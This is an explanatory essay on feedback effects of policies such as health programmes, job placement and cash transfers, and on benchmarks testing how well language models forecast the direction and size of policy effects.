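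Kim used Tanzania's 2002 and 2012 censuses to compare districts where more than 75% of children carried the malaria parasite with districts where fewer than 20% did. Women aged 30 to 49 in the high-malaria districts had 6.1% fewer births, 9.4% fewer child deaths and 3.2% fewer surviving children than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. For an average Tanzanian woman, that means about 0.3 fewer births and 0.065 fewer child deaths, so b is between 3 and 5, depending on whether one calculates it from births or surviving children.

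Replacement can't produce a b that high. Kim attributes the fall in births to parents investing more in each child, and children in the high-malaria districts did gain half a year to a year of schooling. But those districts held only about 3% of Tanzania's population, and the estimate for surviving children is barely statistically distinguishable from zero. The study is good evidence that births fell, but weak evidence about the size of b.

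The three studies are consistent if births rise soon after the nets arrive and fall later, since Wilde and colleagues looked year by year, while the other two measured exposure over longer periods. But they also used different data and methods, so timing may not fully explain their different results.

Births fell after two older campaigns against other diseases. In *Fertility and early-life mortality*, Ager, Hansen and Jensen studied smallpox vaccination in early nineteenth-century Sweden. Infant deaths fell most in counties where smallpox had been deadliest, and the birth rate fell as a result, while the number of surviving children and population growth didn't change. This implies a b of about 1. The result complicates Roodman's account, because Swedish couples had no modern contraception.

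The first antibiotics reached the United States in 1937 and sharply reduced deaths from childhood pneumonia and from infections in childbirth. *Women's Fertility and Labor Market Responses to a Health Innovation* (Bhalotra, Venkataramani and Walther, 2023) found that women then had children later, had fewer of them and were more likely to do paid work. Roodman had reviewed a preliminary study of the same episode, by Bhalotra and other colleagues, which found that safer childbirth raised births by about as much as better child survival reduced them. He wasn't convinced that the data could separate the two effects. But if both effects are real, a vaccine for babies could lower the birth rate, while a drug that protects mothers could raise it.

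### Population can rise for a generation first

A country can have a b above 1 in the long run and still grow for decades. Suppose a programme averts 1,000 child deaths a year. For the first ten years parents don't change their plans, and after that they have 1,200 fewer births a year. After ten years the population is 10,000 larger than it would have been. The gap then shrinks by 200 a year, so it takes another 50 years to close. In practice it would take longer, because the surviving children would have children of their own.

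In practice, the delay between falling child deaths and falling births varies widely. In the study of 20 mostly rich countries, the response of births peaked after about a generation. In many developing countries, women went on having six or more children for decades while child deaths fell. In England, births fell more than 150 years after death rates began to fall, which makes it hard to believe that falling death rates were the main cause. Niger's population tripled between 1975 and Roodman's review in 2014.

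A forecast of b should therefore specify the period it covers. An education ministry planning primary schools for the next ten years should probably allow for nearly all the children a new vaccine saves, and perhaps for some extra births. A forecast for 2070 should allow for a large fall in births. Wilde and colleagues found a short-run rise in births, so they recommend that health programmes come with more money for schools and family planning.

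### Does a larger population cancel the gain in income?

A larger population may be poorer, as Malthusians worry, but it needn't be. Healthier people learn and work better, but if land, machinery and buildings don't increase as fast as the population, each worker has less to work with. Studies of individuals measure only the gains from better health.

In *Disease and Development* (2007), Acemoglu and Johnson tried to measure the total effect using the worldwide spread of new drugs, vaccines and insecticides from the 1940s. Countries that grow richer can afford better health, so comparing health with income would confuse cause and effect. They instead calculated how much each country's mortality should have fallen, based on its 1940 death rates from 15 infectious diseases and the dates of the global breakthroughs against them. If a country had 100 deaths per 100,000 people from tuberculosis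 and 50 from malaria, its predicted mortality would fall from 150 to 50 once a tuberculosis treatment existed, regardless of how well its government used the treatment.

They found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7–2%. At that rate, a country whose life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 would at least double its population. Births evidently hadn't fallen enough to offset the lives saved. Total output rose much less than population, and they found no evidence that income per head increased.

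David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink replied that the analysis should have allowed for each country's life expectancy in 1940. Countries that were already healthy then had less room to improve, but their economies grew faster afterwards. If that growth was a delayed benefit of good health, a comparison that ignored it would make improvements in health look useless or even harmful.

In reply, Acemoglu and Johnson used data going back to 1900 to allow for such delayed effects, tried a different statistical method suggested by their critics' framework, and drew on studies of how health affects individuals. They still found no positive effect on income per head.

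This dispute is hard to settle because the countries with the worst health in 1940 also had the largest health improvements, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of starting out unhealthy from the effect of getting healthier. Roodman describes the same problem in studies of malaria and births. Acemoglu and Johnson's result is good evidence against promises that better health will quickly make a poor country rich, but it doesn't show that health programmes make countries poorer. It also comes from a time when women in most poor countries still had large families, so the population effect would probably be smaller in countries where women now have two or three children.

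Kim's model suggests how both sides could be partly right. When malaria is eradicated in a simulated economy like Tanzania's, income per head eventually rises by 6.8%. If eradication prevented deaths but did nothing for children's ability to learn, income per head would fall by 0.4%, because the population would be larger. In this model, a health programme's effect on income depends on how much illness it prevents among children who would have lived anyway.

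Kim also simulated a vaccine that is 75% effective and found that it raises income per head by 3.9% within one generation. When the model's parents couldn't change how many children they had, the gain was only 1.85%. So the response of births roughly doubles the benefit, and f for income is about −1.1. But Kim set up the model to reproduce the fall in births from the Tanzanian census study. If births respond less elsewhere, the gain will be closer to 1.85%.

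### How to value the added lives

A forecast that population will grow isn't a reason to let children die. A government can offer contraception and keep girls in school if it wants slower growth, and build more classrooms if it expects more children. GiveWell points out that faster population growth doesn't necessarily mean overpopulation or lower living standards.

People who agree on b can still disagree about how it affects a programme's value. GiveWell discusses several views in a post about the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, in response to the philosopher Michael Plant. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. If saving one child means that another is never born, much of the gain in wellbeing disappears, and Plant argues that a total utilitarian should therefore value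 the charity's work substantially less.

A Malthusian would welcome a value of b close to 1, because the population wouldn't grow, but a total utilitarian who expects most lives to be good would prefer b to be 0, because the saved children would then add to the population.

Others judge a death by what the person who died has lost. On the deprivation view, a child who dies at two and would have lived to 70 loses 68 years, and the birth of a sibling doesn't restore any of them. The time-relative interest view also considers how strongly a person is connected to their own future. A baby has almost no plans or sense of a future self, so on this view its death is less bad than a 20-year-old's, even though the baby loses more years. On either view, b doesn't affect how much the child loses by dying.

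## Can language models predict which way a policy will push?

Before an AI policy adviser can estimate how large a feedback will be, it has to forecast which way the policy pushes overall, that is, whether the feedback fraction, f, is below 1, close to 1 or above it.

In the British government's example, rebound offsets only a fifth of the expected gas saving from new boilers (f = 0.2), so a model that ignored rebound entirely would still correctly predict that gas use falls. A test of direction wouldn't detect that the model overstates the saving by a quarter, though it can detect a model that misses a backfire or predicts that a widened interstate will stay clear.

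### Forty published policy evaluations

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested whether language models could work out the effects of 40 real policies. Economists and other social scientists had already measured these effects, using randomised trials or other methods designed to isolate cause and effect. The paper classed 13 of the findings as obvious, six as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive, based on whether an informed layperson would expect them. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, because the fine replaced a moral obligation to be on time with a price for being late.

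For 14 policies, four models answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. For the other 26, they chose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". Each model answered every question ten times in each of five wordings, which makes 8,000 answers in total. The models were right 79.6% of the time.

That figure is flattering. The models scored 98.7% on the yes/no questions, but the correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100%. On the 26 directional questions they scored 69.3%, where random guessing would give about 33%. The models differed a lot:

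| Model | All 26 directional cases | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

### Are counter-intuitive findings harder to predict?

He concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but often fail to reason with it when a finding contradicts intuition. The table provides little support for this, since three of the four models did slightly better on the counter-intuitive directional cases than on all directional cases. On average, the models scored 69% on the counter-intuitive directional cases and 68.2% on the obvious ones.

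Two cases also account for many of the errors. The models were right only 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% about American laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which the benchmark counts as increasing violent crime. They averaged about 79% on the other six counter-intuitive cases, well above their score on the obvious ones. Researchers still debate the handgun result, as He acknowledges, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

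The wording of the questions could also explain some of the errors. He asked what would have happened if the government had *not* adopted the policy, so the correct answer for the daycare fines is "decrease". A model that correctly links the fines to more lateness but doesn't reverse the direction will get it wrong. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes this to misleading intuitions, but a failure to reverse the direction would produce the same pattern. It would also help explain why the models missed almost a third of the obvious cases.

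The results for each prompt are more favourable to He's conclusion. (The last column is calculated from the published averages.)

| Prompt | 8 counter-intuitive cases | Other 18 directional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Model told it is an experienced econometrician | 65% | 48% |
| Model told to think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Model told to list mechanisms and confounders, then predict | 85% | 98% |
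| Model told that some analysts see no effect | 42% | 31% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped with both kinds of case, but it left the models wrong on about 16% of the counter-intuitive answers and only 3% of the others. Perhaps reasoning fixed most of the careless reversals, and the remaining errors came from failing to expect a surprising result. That would support a weaker version of He's claim. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models were making the same mistakes consistently. Still, eight cases, two of them unusually hard, can't show how general the problem is.

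People also disagree about what is counter-intuitive. He made the classification, and three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine then tried to predict the 40 findings. Each got 25 or 26 right. Their agreement was 0.32, which statisticians usually call "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models may have memorised some answers instead of working them out. All the studies date from 1990 to 2020, and He chose ones prominent enough to be in the models' training data. The models did no better on studies with more citations, which He takes as evidence that they weren't simply recalling famous results, but this is a weak test because nearly all the studies are well known. Memorisation matters here because an official asking about a new policy needs a forecast of an outcome that no model could have memorised.

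None of the 40 cases appears to be about energy rebound, traffic on wider roads or births after child deaths fall. The daycare fine comes closest to a backfire, since the parents' response defeated its purpose. But the parents were reacting to a change in what the fine meant, whereas drivers on a new lane are reacting to a quicker trip. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would expect the lane to fill up.

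### When a related study points the other way

When analysts consider a policy, the only study they have is often of something similar in another place. New air conditioners raised electricity use in Mexico, for example, but Novan and Smith found that new units reduced it elsewhere. An adviser has to decide which result applies.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) built a much larger benchmark to test this in *EconCausal*. They used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. Three economics professors checked 206 of the findings and judged the result mostly or clearly right in about 98% of them.

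When 19 models saw only the setting, the cause and the outcome, the best of them predicted about 84% of the results correctly. In a harder task, the models also saw the result of a related study from another setting. The researchers made 415 such pairs. The two studies had the same result in 291 pairs and different results in 124, including 50 in which one found an increase and the other a decrease. These are the models' average scores, along with those from two comparison tests:

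| What the models saw | Related study agrees | Related study disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The target setting only | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| The target setting and an unrelated study | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The target setting and the related study | 87.7% | 44.3% |

Showing the models a related study raised their accuracy by about 4 points when its result matched the correct answer and lowered it by 11.5 points when it didn't. Across all 415 pairs, accuracy barely changed, going from 75.1% to 74.8%. A program that always copied the related study's result would have scored 70.1%. An unrelated study also lowered accuracy by about 4 points, so some of the harm may come from distraction. But when the related study's result differed from the correct answer, the models still gave that result 44% of the time.

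This matters for advisers that search for evidence. When asked about a city where people already cool their homes as much as they want, an adviser's search tool might find the Mexican air conditioner study. Judging by the results above, a typical model would then be more likely to forecast a rise in electricity use than if it had found nothing.

When the related study disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which came next with 66.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. So language models don't inevitably follow a misleading precedent.

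Gemini may have memorized some of the findings during training. Lee and colleagues gave each model the details of 68 findings and asked which papers they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 78% of them, and GPT-5.2 did so for 7%. However, Gemini was no more accurate on the findings whose papers it could name. The researchers also tested the models on 101 new pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. Gemini's overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, below that of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model. The average for all 19 models fell only from 74.8% to 72.2%, so memorization probably explains little of their overall performance, although the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways.

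Conflicting studies are hard for people too. Three economists each answered ten of the paired questions. When the related study disagreed, they were right 47.2% of the time, while the commercial models averaged 36.3% on the same questions. There were too few questions to establish that economists are better than the models.

### Predicting that nothing will happen

Models were worst at predicting null results, meaning findings of no statistically significant effect. Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, the 19 models correctly identified 77.6% of increases and 64.0% of decreases, but only 19.2% of null results. For the finance papers, they identified 10% of null results.

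An adviser needs to recognise null results because many plausible feedbacks are negligible. Fowlie and colleagues found no clear evidence that families in Michigan turned up the heating after getting free insulation, even though it is easy to explain why they would. An adviser that predicts an effect whenever it can think of a mechanism will produce many false alarms.

Suppose a policy has ten possible feedbacks, two of which matter. A model that detects 78% of the real ones and dismisses 19% of the negligible ones will average 1.6 correct warnings and 6.5 false alarms. The benchmark's rates may not apply to feedbacks, but a model would need to be far better at dismissing negligible effects before officials could rely on its warnings.

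An adviser needs to predict whether a feedback will be large enough to matter, though, and a null result in a journal doesn't quite establish that. A small study can miss a large feedback, and a study of millions of electricity bills can detect one too small to matter. Defining "no change" by size would be more useful. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this in a test about policy changes affecting fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The test counts activity as stable if it stays within 20% of what a statistical model predicts without the policy. "Stable" is the right answer to 13 of the 40 questions, so a language model that always predicts a change will get at least those 13 wrong.

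Models may also have learned to expect effects because journals mostly publish papers that find them. Increases and decreases greatly outnumber null results in EconCausal, so a model can score well there by guessing that something happened. That tendency is bad in an adviser assessing possible feedbacks, most of which may be trivial. Models also rarely answer "unknown" when they lack the information to decide. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and gave GPT-4o, an older model, that option, it chose it less than 10% of the time.

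Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. Without seeing any data, the model correctly predicted 83% of the findings that reported an effect and 16% of the null results. It had some ability to identify studies that would find nothing, predicting a significant effect for 61% of the papers with null results, compared with 80% of papers overall. Only about 100 of the papers had null results, and biomedical findings aren't policy forecasts, but the pattern is very similar to the one in economics.

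### Leading questions and longer reasoning

The wording of a question can push models the other way, towards predicting no effect. One of He's prompts cited fictional analysts who thought the policy had made no meaningful difference. This lowered accuracy on the directional questions from 72% with the plain question to 34%. The econometrician prompt lowered it to 53%, and 65% of the errors it produced were "no significant change", perhaps because the models associate econometricians with caution.

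"No significant change" is the wrong answer to all 26 directional questions, and both prompts pushed the models towards it. So the experiment doesn't show whether the same push would help models recognise policies that had no effect. But it suggests that an official who asks "Isn't the rebound negligible?" may get a different forecast from one who asks "How much of the saving will we lose?"

Research on other subjects has found similar effects. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), six models agreed more with an opinion when the wording nudged them towards it, on topics from moral judgments to open debates. In *FramingQA* (2026), which covers factual questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on whether the question named the correct option or a wrong one.

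Irrelevant information can also make models less accurate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Asking models to explain their answers raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the passage lowered it just as much when they did. The problems had calculated answers and weren't policy forecasts, but a long government briefing could easily contain similar distractions.

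Longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from misleading evidence either. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the models a false result for the related study, trying all three wrong results for each pair. The models' answers changed with the stated result in 49% of cases. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 models from low to high, or switching on reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on average. Telling the models to give more weight to the target setting than to the example didn't change the overall pattern.

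Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to help most when a model has to work through a question's logic, as with He's reversed questions. It helps less when the prompt contains a false claim, because the model can build a longer argument on that claim.

### Do models favour government intervention?

Most of the EconCausal team also looked for a political lean in the models' errors. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to identify where political expectations diverge among the benchmark's 10,490 findings. The models received a description of each finding without its result and predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed in 1,056 cases. A typical case is a minimum wage increase, which a free-market supporter would expect to reduce employment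 and a supporter of intervention might not.

In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation, the intervention side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. Twenty language models predicted these results. They were right 70.3% of the time when the intervention side was correct and 59.8% when the market side was correct, and 17 of the 20 were more accurate when the intervention side was correct. The gap in accuracy averaged 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for models that anyone can download. It was about 20 points in health care and only 1 point in trade.

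Lee and colleagues checked several other explanations. The gap was still 9.5 points after they matched cases by subject and difficulty. It also remained when they changed the prompt, including when they reversed the order of the results each outlook expected. Showing the models an example that favoured one side didn't reliably correct it.

The models' errors leaned the same way, but only slightly. Intervention-leaning errors outnumbered market-leaning ones by an average of 2.3% of all errors among commercial models and 7.3% among downloadable models.

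Models could be more accurate when the intervention side is right without having any political preference. They could have learned that journals publish more results favoring intervention, and guessed that way when unsure. The intervention side was right in 57.7% of the cases, and when the models picked one of the two sides, they picked intervention 59.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues accept that the mix of published findings may contribute to the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that models are less reliable on one side of these disputes than that they have a political preference.

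The gap also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the market side was right, and their errors more often favoured the market side. The newest models in the study tended to move in this direction, so a government shouldn't assume that every AI adviser favours intervention.

A political lean also wouldn't necessarily make a model ignore feedbacks. Opponents of efficiency standards often cite rebound, and opponents of road building induced traffic. A model that leaned toward one camp might overstate one of these effects and understate the other. The study doesn't test either effect, so an evaluator would have to check them separately.

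### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced the leading models in all three studies. The strongest model was GPT-5.2 in He's study and Gemini 3.1 Pro in EconCausal, and the newest models in the ideology study are from about the same generation. By autumn 2026, Li and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which appear in the three studies.

GPT-5.2 had already scored 94% on He's directional questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually set aside a misleading related study. Their successors may well perform both tasks easily. The difficulty with predicting null results seems more persistent, since GPT-6 Sol still had it. A model that rarely predicts "no effect" might still do well if it could predict that an effect will be tiny. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests several of the newer models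 on this ability.

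## Can AI forecast how large an effect will be?

Officials usually need to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. A scheme that finds work for 50 in every 1,000 job seekers may be worth its cost, while one that finds work for 5 probably isn't, and "employment will rise" is a correct forecast for both. Forecasts of size are hard to test because language models' training data probably covers most published studies. Vivalt avoided this problem by choosing studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

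Economists often register a plan before they run a study, stating who will receive what, which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Vivalt collected plans for studies whose results first became public in 2026. Without access to the finished papers, Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into numerical questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them. This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the published results. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, on subjects such as AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, property tax appeals and rewards for using less electricity at peak times. Six models then forecast the effects from the plans alone, without web access.

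### How large the errors were

The studies measure test scores, purchases, loneliness and other outcomes, so Vivalt converts the effects to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The SD describes how much an outcome varies from person to person. If pupils' test scores have an SD of 15 points, a programme that raises them by 3 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD depends on how common "yes" is. If 37% of people have a stable job, the SD is √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 48 percentage points.

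GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on the test or 2.6 percentage points of employment. The mean error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 standard deviations, because a minority of forecasts were far off.

Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error. Each error is multiplied by itself before averaging, so one miss of 0.4 SD counts as much as 16 misses of 0.1. Vivalt averages within each paper first and then across papers, which stops a paper with hundreds of questions from dominating. The square root turns the result back into SDs:

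| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.20 |

GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 39% lower than that of a rule that always predicts the average effect in the other papers. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used results that nobody would have known in advance. Some of the models' remaining error comes from chance in the trials, which even a perfect forecaster could not predict. Vivalt could subtract this part of the error for 19 of the papers, which left a mean squared error of 0.015 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.032 for the rule.

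The models also tended to forecast larger effects when the reported effects were larger, so even if a model rarely predicts "no effect", its forecasts may still indicate when an effect will be tiny.

It is less clear how much better the models are than other methods. Vivalt also predicted results by averaging earlier studies of the same kind of programme, using an older collection of development research. After the effects were rescaled to a similar size, that method had a mean squared error of 0.035, but there were so few papers that the difference between its error and GPT-6 Astra's could be due to chance. Economists didn't forecast the same studies, so the results don't show whether an official would do better to ask a model or an expert.

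### Could the models have known the answers?

GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on April 30, 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers released from May. Researchers often discuss their results before a paper appears, so Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures and found some in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a comment to the media. Vivalt dropped the whole paper if any of the study's results had come out early. The models also had to report whether they recalled a result. They reported recalling results from some of the papers Vivalt had already excluded, but from none of the remaining ones.

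As a further check, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, since those forecasts were the most likely to have benefited from leaked results. GPT-6 Astra still beat the average of the others with almost half its papers removed, so leaks probably don't explain its performance.

Legitimate information in the plans could also have helped the models. Of the 21 papers used to test GPT-6 Astra, three had plans that reported pilot findings. One of these plans, for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions, gave the gaps the researchers had seen in their pilot. The three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without them, the model's mean squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for forecasts based on the other papers' average, so its lead was about as large as before. Studies with longer plans also tended to be easier to forecast. An official with only a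 one-line policy idea would probably get larger errors than Vivalt found.

### Do the models know how uncertain they are?

Vivalt also asked the models for a range around each forecast, with a 10% chance that the result would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above. If a model's ranges are well calibrated, 80% of results should fall inside them. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% did. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, only 65% did, so its ranges were too narrow.

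The models also gave wider ranges for results that turned out to be harder to predict. This is useful in an adviser because an official can commission a trial where the range is wide and save the money where it is narrow. But the ranges only describe uncertainty about what a particular study will report, not the possibility that a nationwide policy will work differently from the study.

### What an ordinary trial misses

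Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with, 37 used some form of randomised design. The other two compared places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. One covered school phone bans, and the other covered limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. The drinks study supplied 14 of GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions, and the phone study supplied none.

A standard randomised trial assumes that treating one person has no effect on anyone else. Job-search help can break this assumption. Suppose 100 people in a town are competing for 40 jobs. A programme picks 50 of them at random and coaches them to write better applications, but employers still have only 40 jobs to fill.

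| | Coached group (50) | Comparison group (50) | Total with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| With the programme | 25 | 15 | 40 |

In the trial, 50% of the coached group got jobs, compared with 30% of the comparison group, for a measured gain of 20 percentage points. Coaching raised participants' chances by only 10 of those points, from 40% to 50%. The other 10 come from the harm to the comparison group. If the government relies on this estimate and coaches all 100 people, it will expect 60 of them to find work, but only 40 will. The feedback fraction, f, is 1.

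A model should forecast 20 points for this trial and zero for the national programme. Vivalt's method would give full marks for the 20 and wouldn't test the national forecast. A model that accounted for the competition for jobs would even forecast a larger trial result than one that ignored it, because it would predict worse outcomes for the comparison group. A model could therefore score well on such questions whether it accounts for feedbacks fully or not at all.

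More trials of the usual kind won't fix this, because they are typically small, and small trials mostly measure partial effects. In *Experimentation at Scale*, Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017) reviewed 15 years of published programme trials in developing countries and found that they typically treated few people and randomised small units.

### Job placement in France

Researchers can measure these effects by treating a larger share of people in some places than in others. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012) with a French programme for graduates under 30 who had struggled to find work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker and earned most of their fee only if the participant found a lasting job and kept it.

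The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to offer the programme to nobody, and the others to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose who would get an offer within each area. An ordinary trial compares people who did and didn't get an offer in the same area. This design also compares people without an offer in areas where others got one with people in areas where nobody did. If the programme doesn't affect people without an offer, both should do equally well.

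Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than people in the same area who weren't. But the people who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than job seekers in areas with no programme. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the comparison group's loss. An offer raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

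Fewer than half of the people offered a place took it up, so the effect on actual participants was larger. A standard comparison within areas would show 57 extra long-term jobs for every 1,000 participants. Comparing participants with people in areas without the programme gives only 36. The programme areas also had about 2,300 non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and Crépon and colleagues estimate that 48 of them lost out on a job. The net effect is a loss of 12 jobs. If we take the 57 as the direct effect, f is about 1.2, which means the programme backfired.

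Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss too seriously, because the margin of error easily includes zero. The 2.1-point loss is itself only weakly significant, and the 1.3-point loss for fixed-term contracts alone could be due to chance. The losses also didn't clearly grow with the share of people treated. That may be because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so treating 75% of them instead of 25% raised the treated share of the competition by less than 10 points. The study also couldn't measure losses among ineligible job seekers, and any such losses would make f higher.

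Differences between areas make displacement more believable. In areas with high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, people who weren't offered coaching were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job. There was no clear loss elsewhere. We would expect this if employers had few openings and coaching mostly changed who filled them. In a stronger labour market, firms can respond to better applicants by hiring more people.

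The programme's benefits were also short-lived, and after 12 months people who had been offered it were no more likely to have a job than the others. *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary from the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, says that without the comparison across areas, the study would have concluded that counselling worked in the short run. A model that accurately forecast the results of a trial without that comparison would have led the French labour ministry to the same mistake.

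The apparent gain and the loss to outsiders were also both slightly smaller than the typical error that Vivalt's study implies. For an outcome about as common as a long-term job was in France, GPT-6 Astra's median error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Its errors might be smaller for job counselling, where few people would expect a large effect. But an adviser could ask the right questions about displacement and still be unable to say whether the programme would create jobs.

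### Cash payments in Kenya

The Kenyan cash experiment described at the start used a similar design, and its effect on outsiders was positive. Egger and colleagues divided 653 villages into 68 clusters. In about half of the clusters, chosen at random, two-thirds of the villages received payments, and in the rest one-third did. In each village that received payments, the money went to every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, which was about a third of all households.

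About 18 months after the payments began, recipients were spending 11.6% more than similar households in villages without payments. That figure understates the gain, because money was also reaching the comparison villages. The average household lived within 2 kilometres of seven other villages, and people shopped and worked in them. After accounting for payments made nearby, Egger and colleagues estimated that recipients' spending rose by 13.4%, or $339 a year adjusted for local prices.

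Households that received nothing were spending $335 more, almost as much as recipients were. A study that compared changes in spending between recipients and everybody else would therefore have missed nearly all of the benefit in Kenya, whereas this kind of comparison overstates the effect of a programme in France.

The difference probably depends on what was scarce. French job seekers were competing for a limited number of openings, so when one did better, another did worse. Kenyan shops and mills had spare capacity. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, so it could serve more people without hiring many staff or raising prices. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues call this explanation plausible but speculative. One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity that made the payments, although the team registered plans for most of the analysis beforehand.

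The same kind of programme can have different side effects elsewhere. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) contrasts Kenya with Mexico, where transfers of goods noticeably changed local prices. Sometimes researchers look for side effects and find almost none. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2020) describes a Rwandan trial of job training and cash in which the share of people treated varied between villages because of chance in the lotteries. That share had no detectable effect on the main outcomes for participants or anyone else.

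An adviser therefore can't correct trial results by reducing them all by the same percentage. Halving every estimate would still make the French programme look useful, and would make the Kenyan one look much worse than it was. The adviser has to work out what people in a particular place compete for, and whether there is enough of it for everyone.

### Forecasting how a whole platform responds

*No Note Is an Island*, a recent test of language models on Weibo's fact-checking notes, does include forecasts for a whole system instead of a treated group. The forecasts cover what happened after five rule changes between 2023 and 2025, such as letting more people write notes or paying people to write them. Four models and 12 people who knew the feature well received the text of the new rules and up to 90 days of earlier data. For each change, they had to predict whether four measures of activity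 would rise, fall or stay about the same in days 1–14 and in days 29–90, for a total of 40 questions.

| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| People (average of 12) | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |

Always answering "rise" would score 40%, so only GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of a crude guess. Its lead over the average person is about seven questions out of 40. The 40 questions aren't independent, because all eight about each rule change depend on the same event. A forecaster that misjudges how popular payments will be may get several wrong at once. Five events are too few to show that the model is generally better than people at this.

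GPT-6 Astra may also have benefited from hindsight. All five rule changes, and the 90 days after each, were over before its training data ended in April 2026. It is unlikely to have memorised the exact answers, because they came from the researchers' statistical analysis, but its training data could have included posts or news about how the changes went. Vivalt's precautions against leaks would have ruled out all of these questions.

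The payments illustrate why whole-system forecasts are worth testing. From May 2025, Weibo paid 5 to 50 yuan for approved notes. People submitted more notes than expected from the earlier trend, and more notes appeared on the site. But by the second and third months, the average note got fewer likes, comments and reposts than expected. Perhaps readers spread their attention over more notes, or the money attracted weaker ones. Other things were changing on Weibo too, and there was no comparison group, so the payments may not have caused the decline. Even so, a forecast of only the number of notes would have missed the decline in engagement per note.

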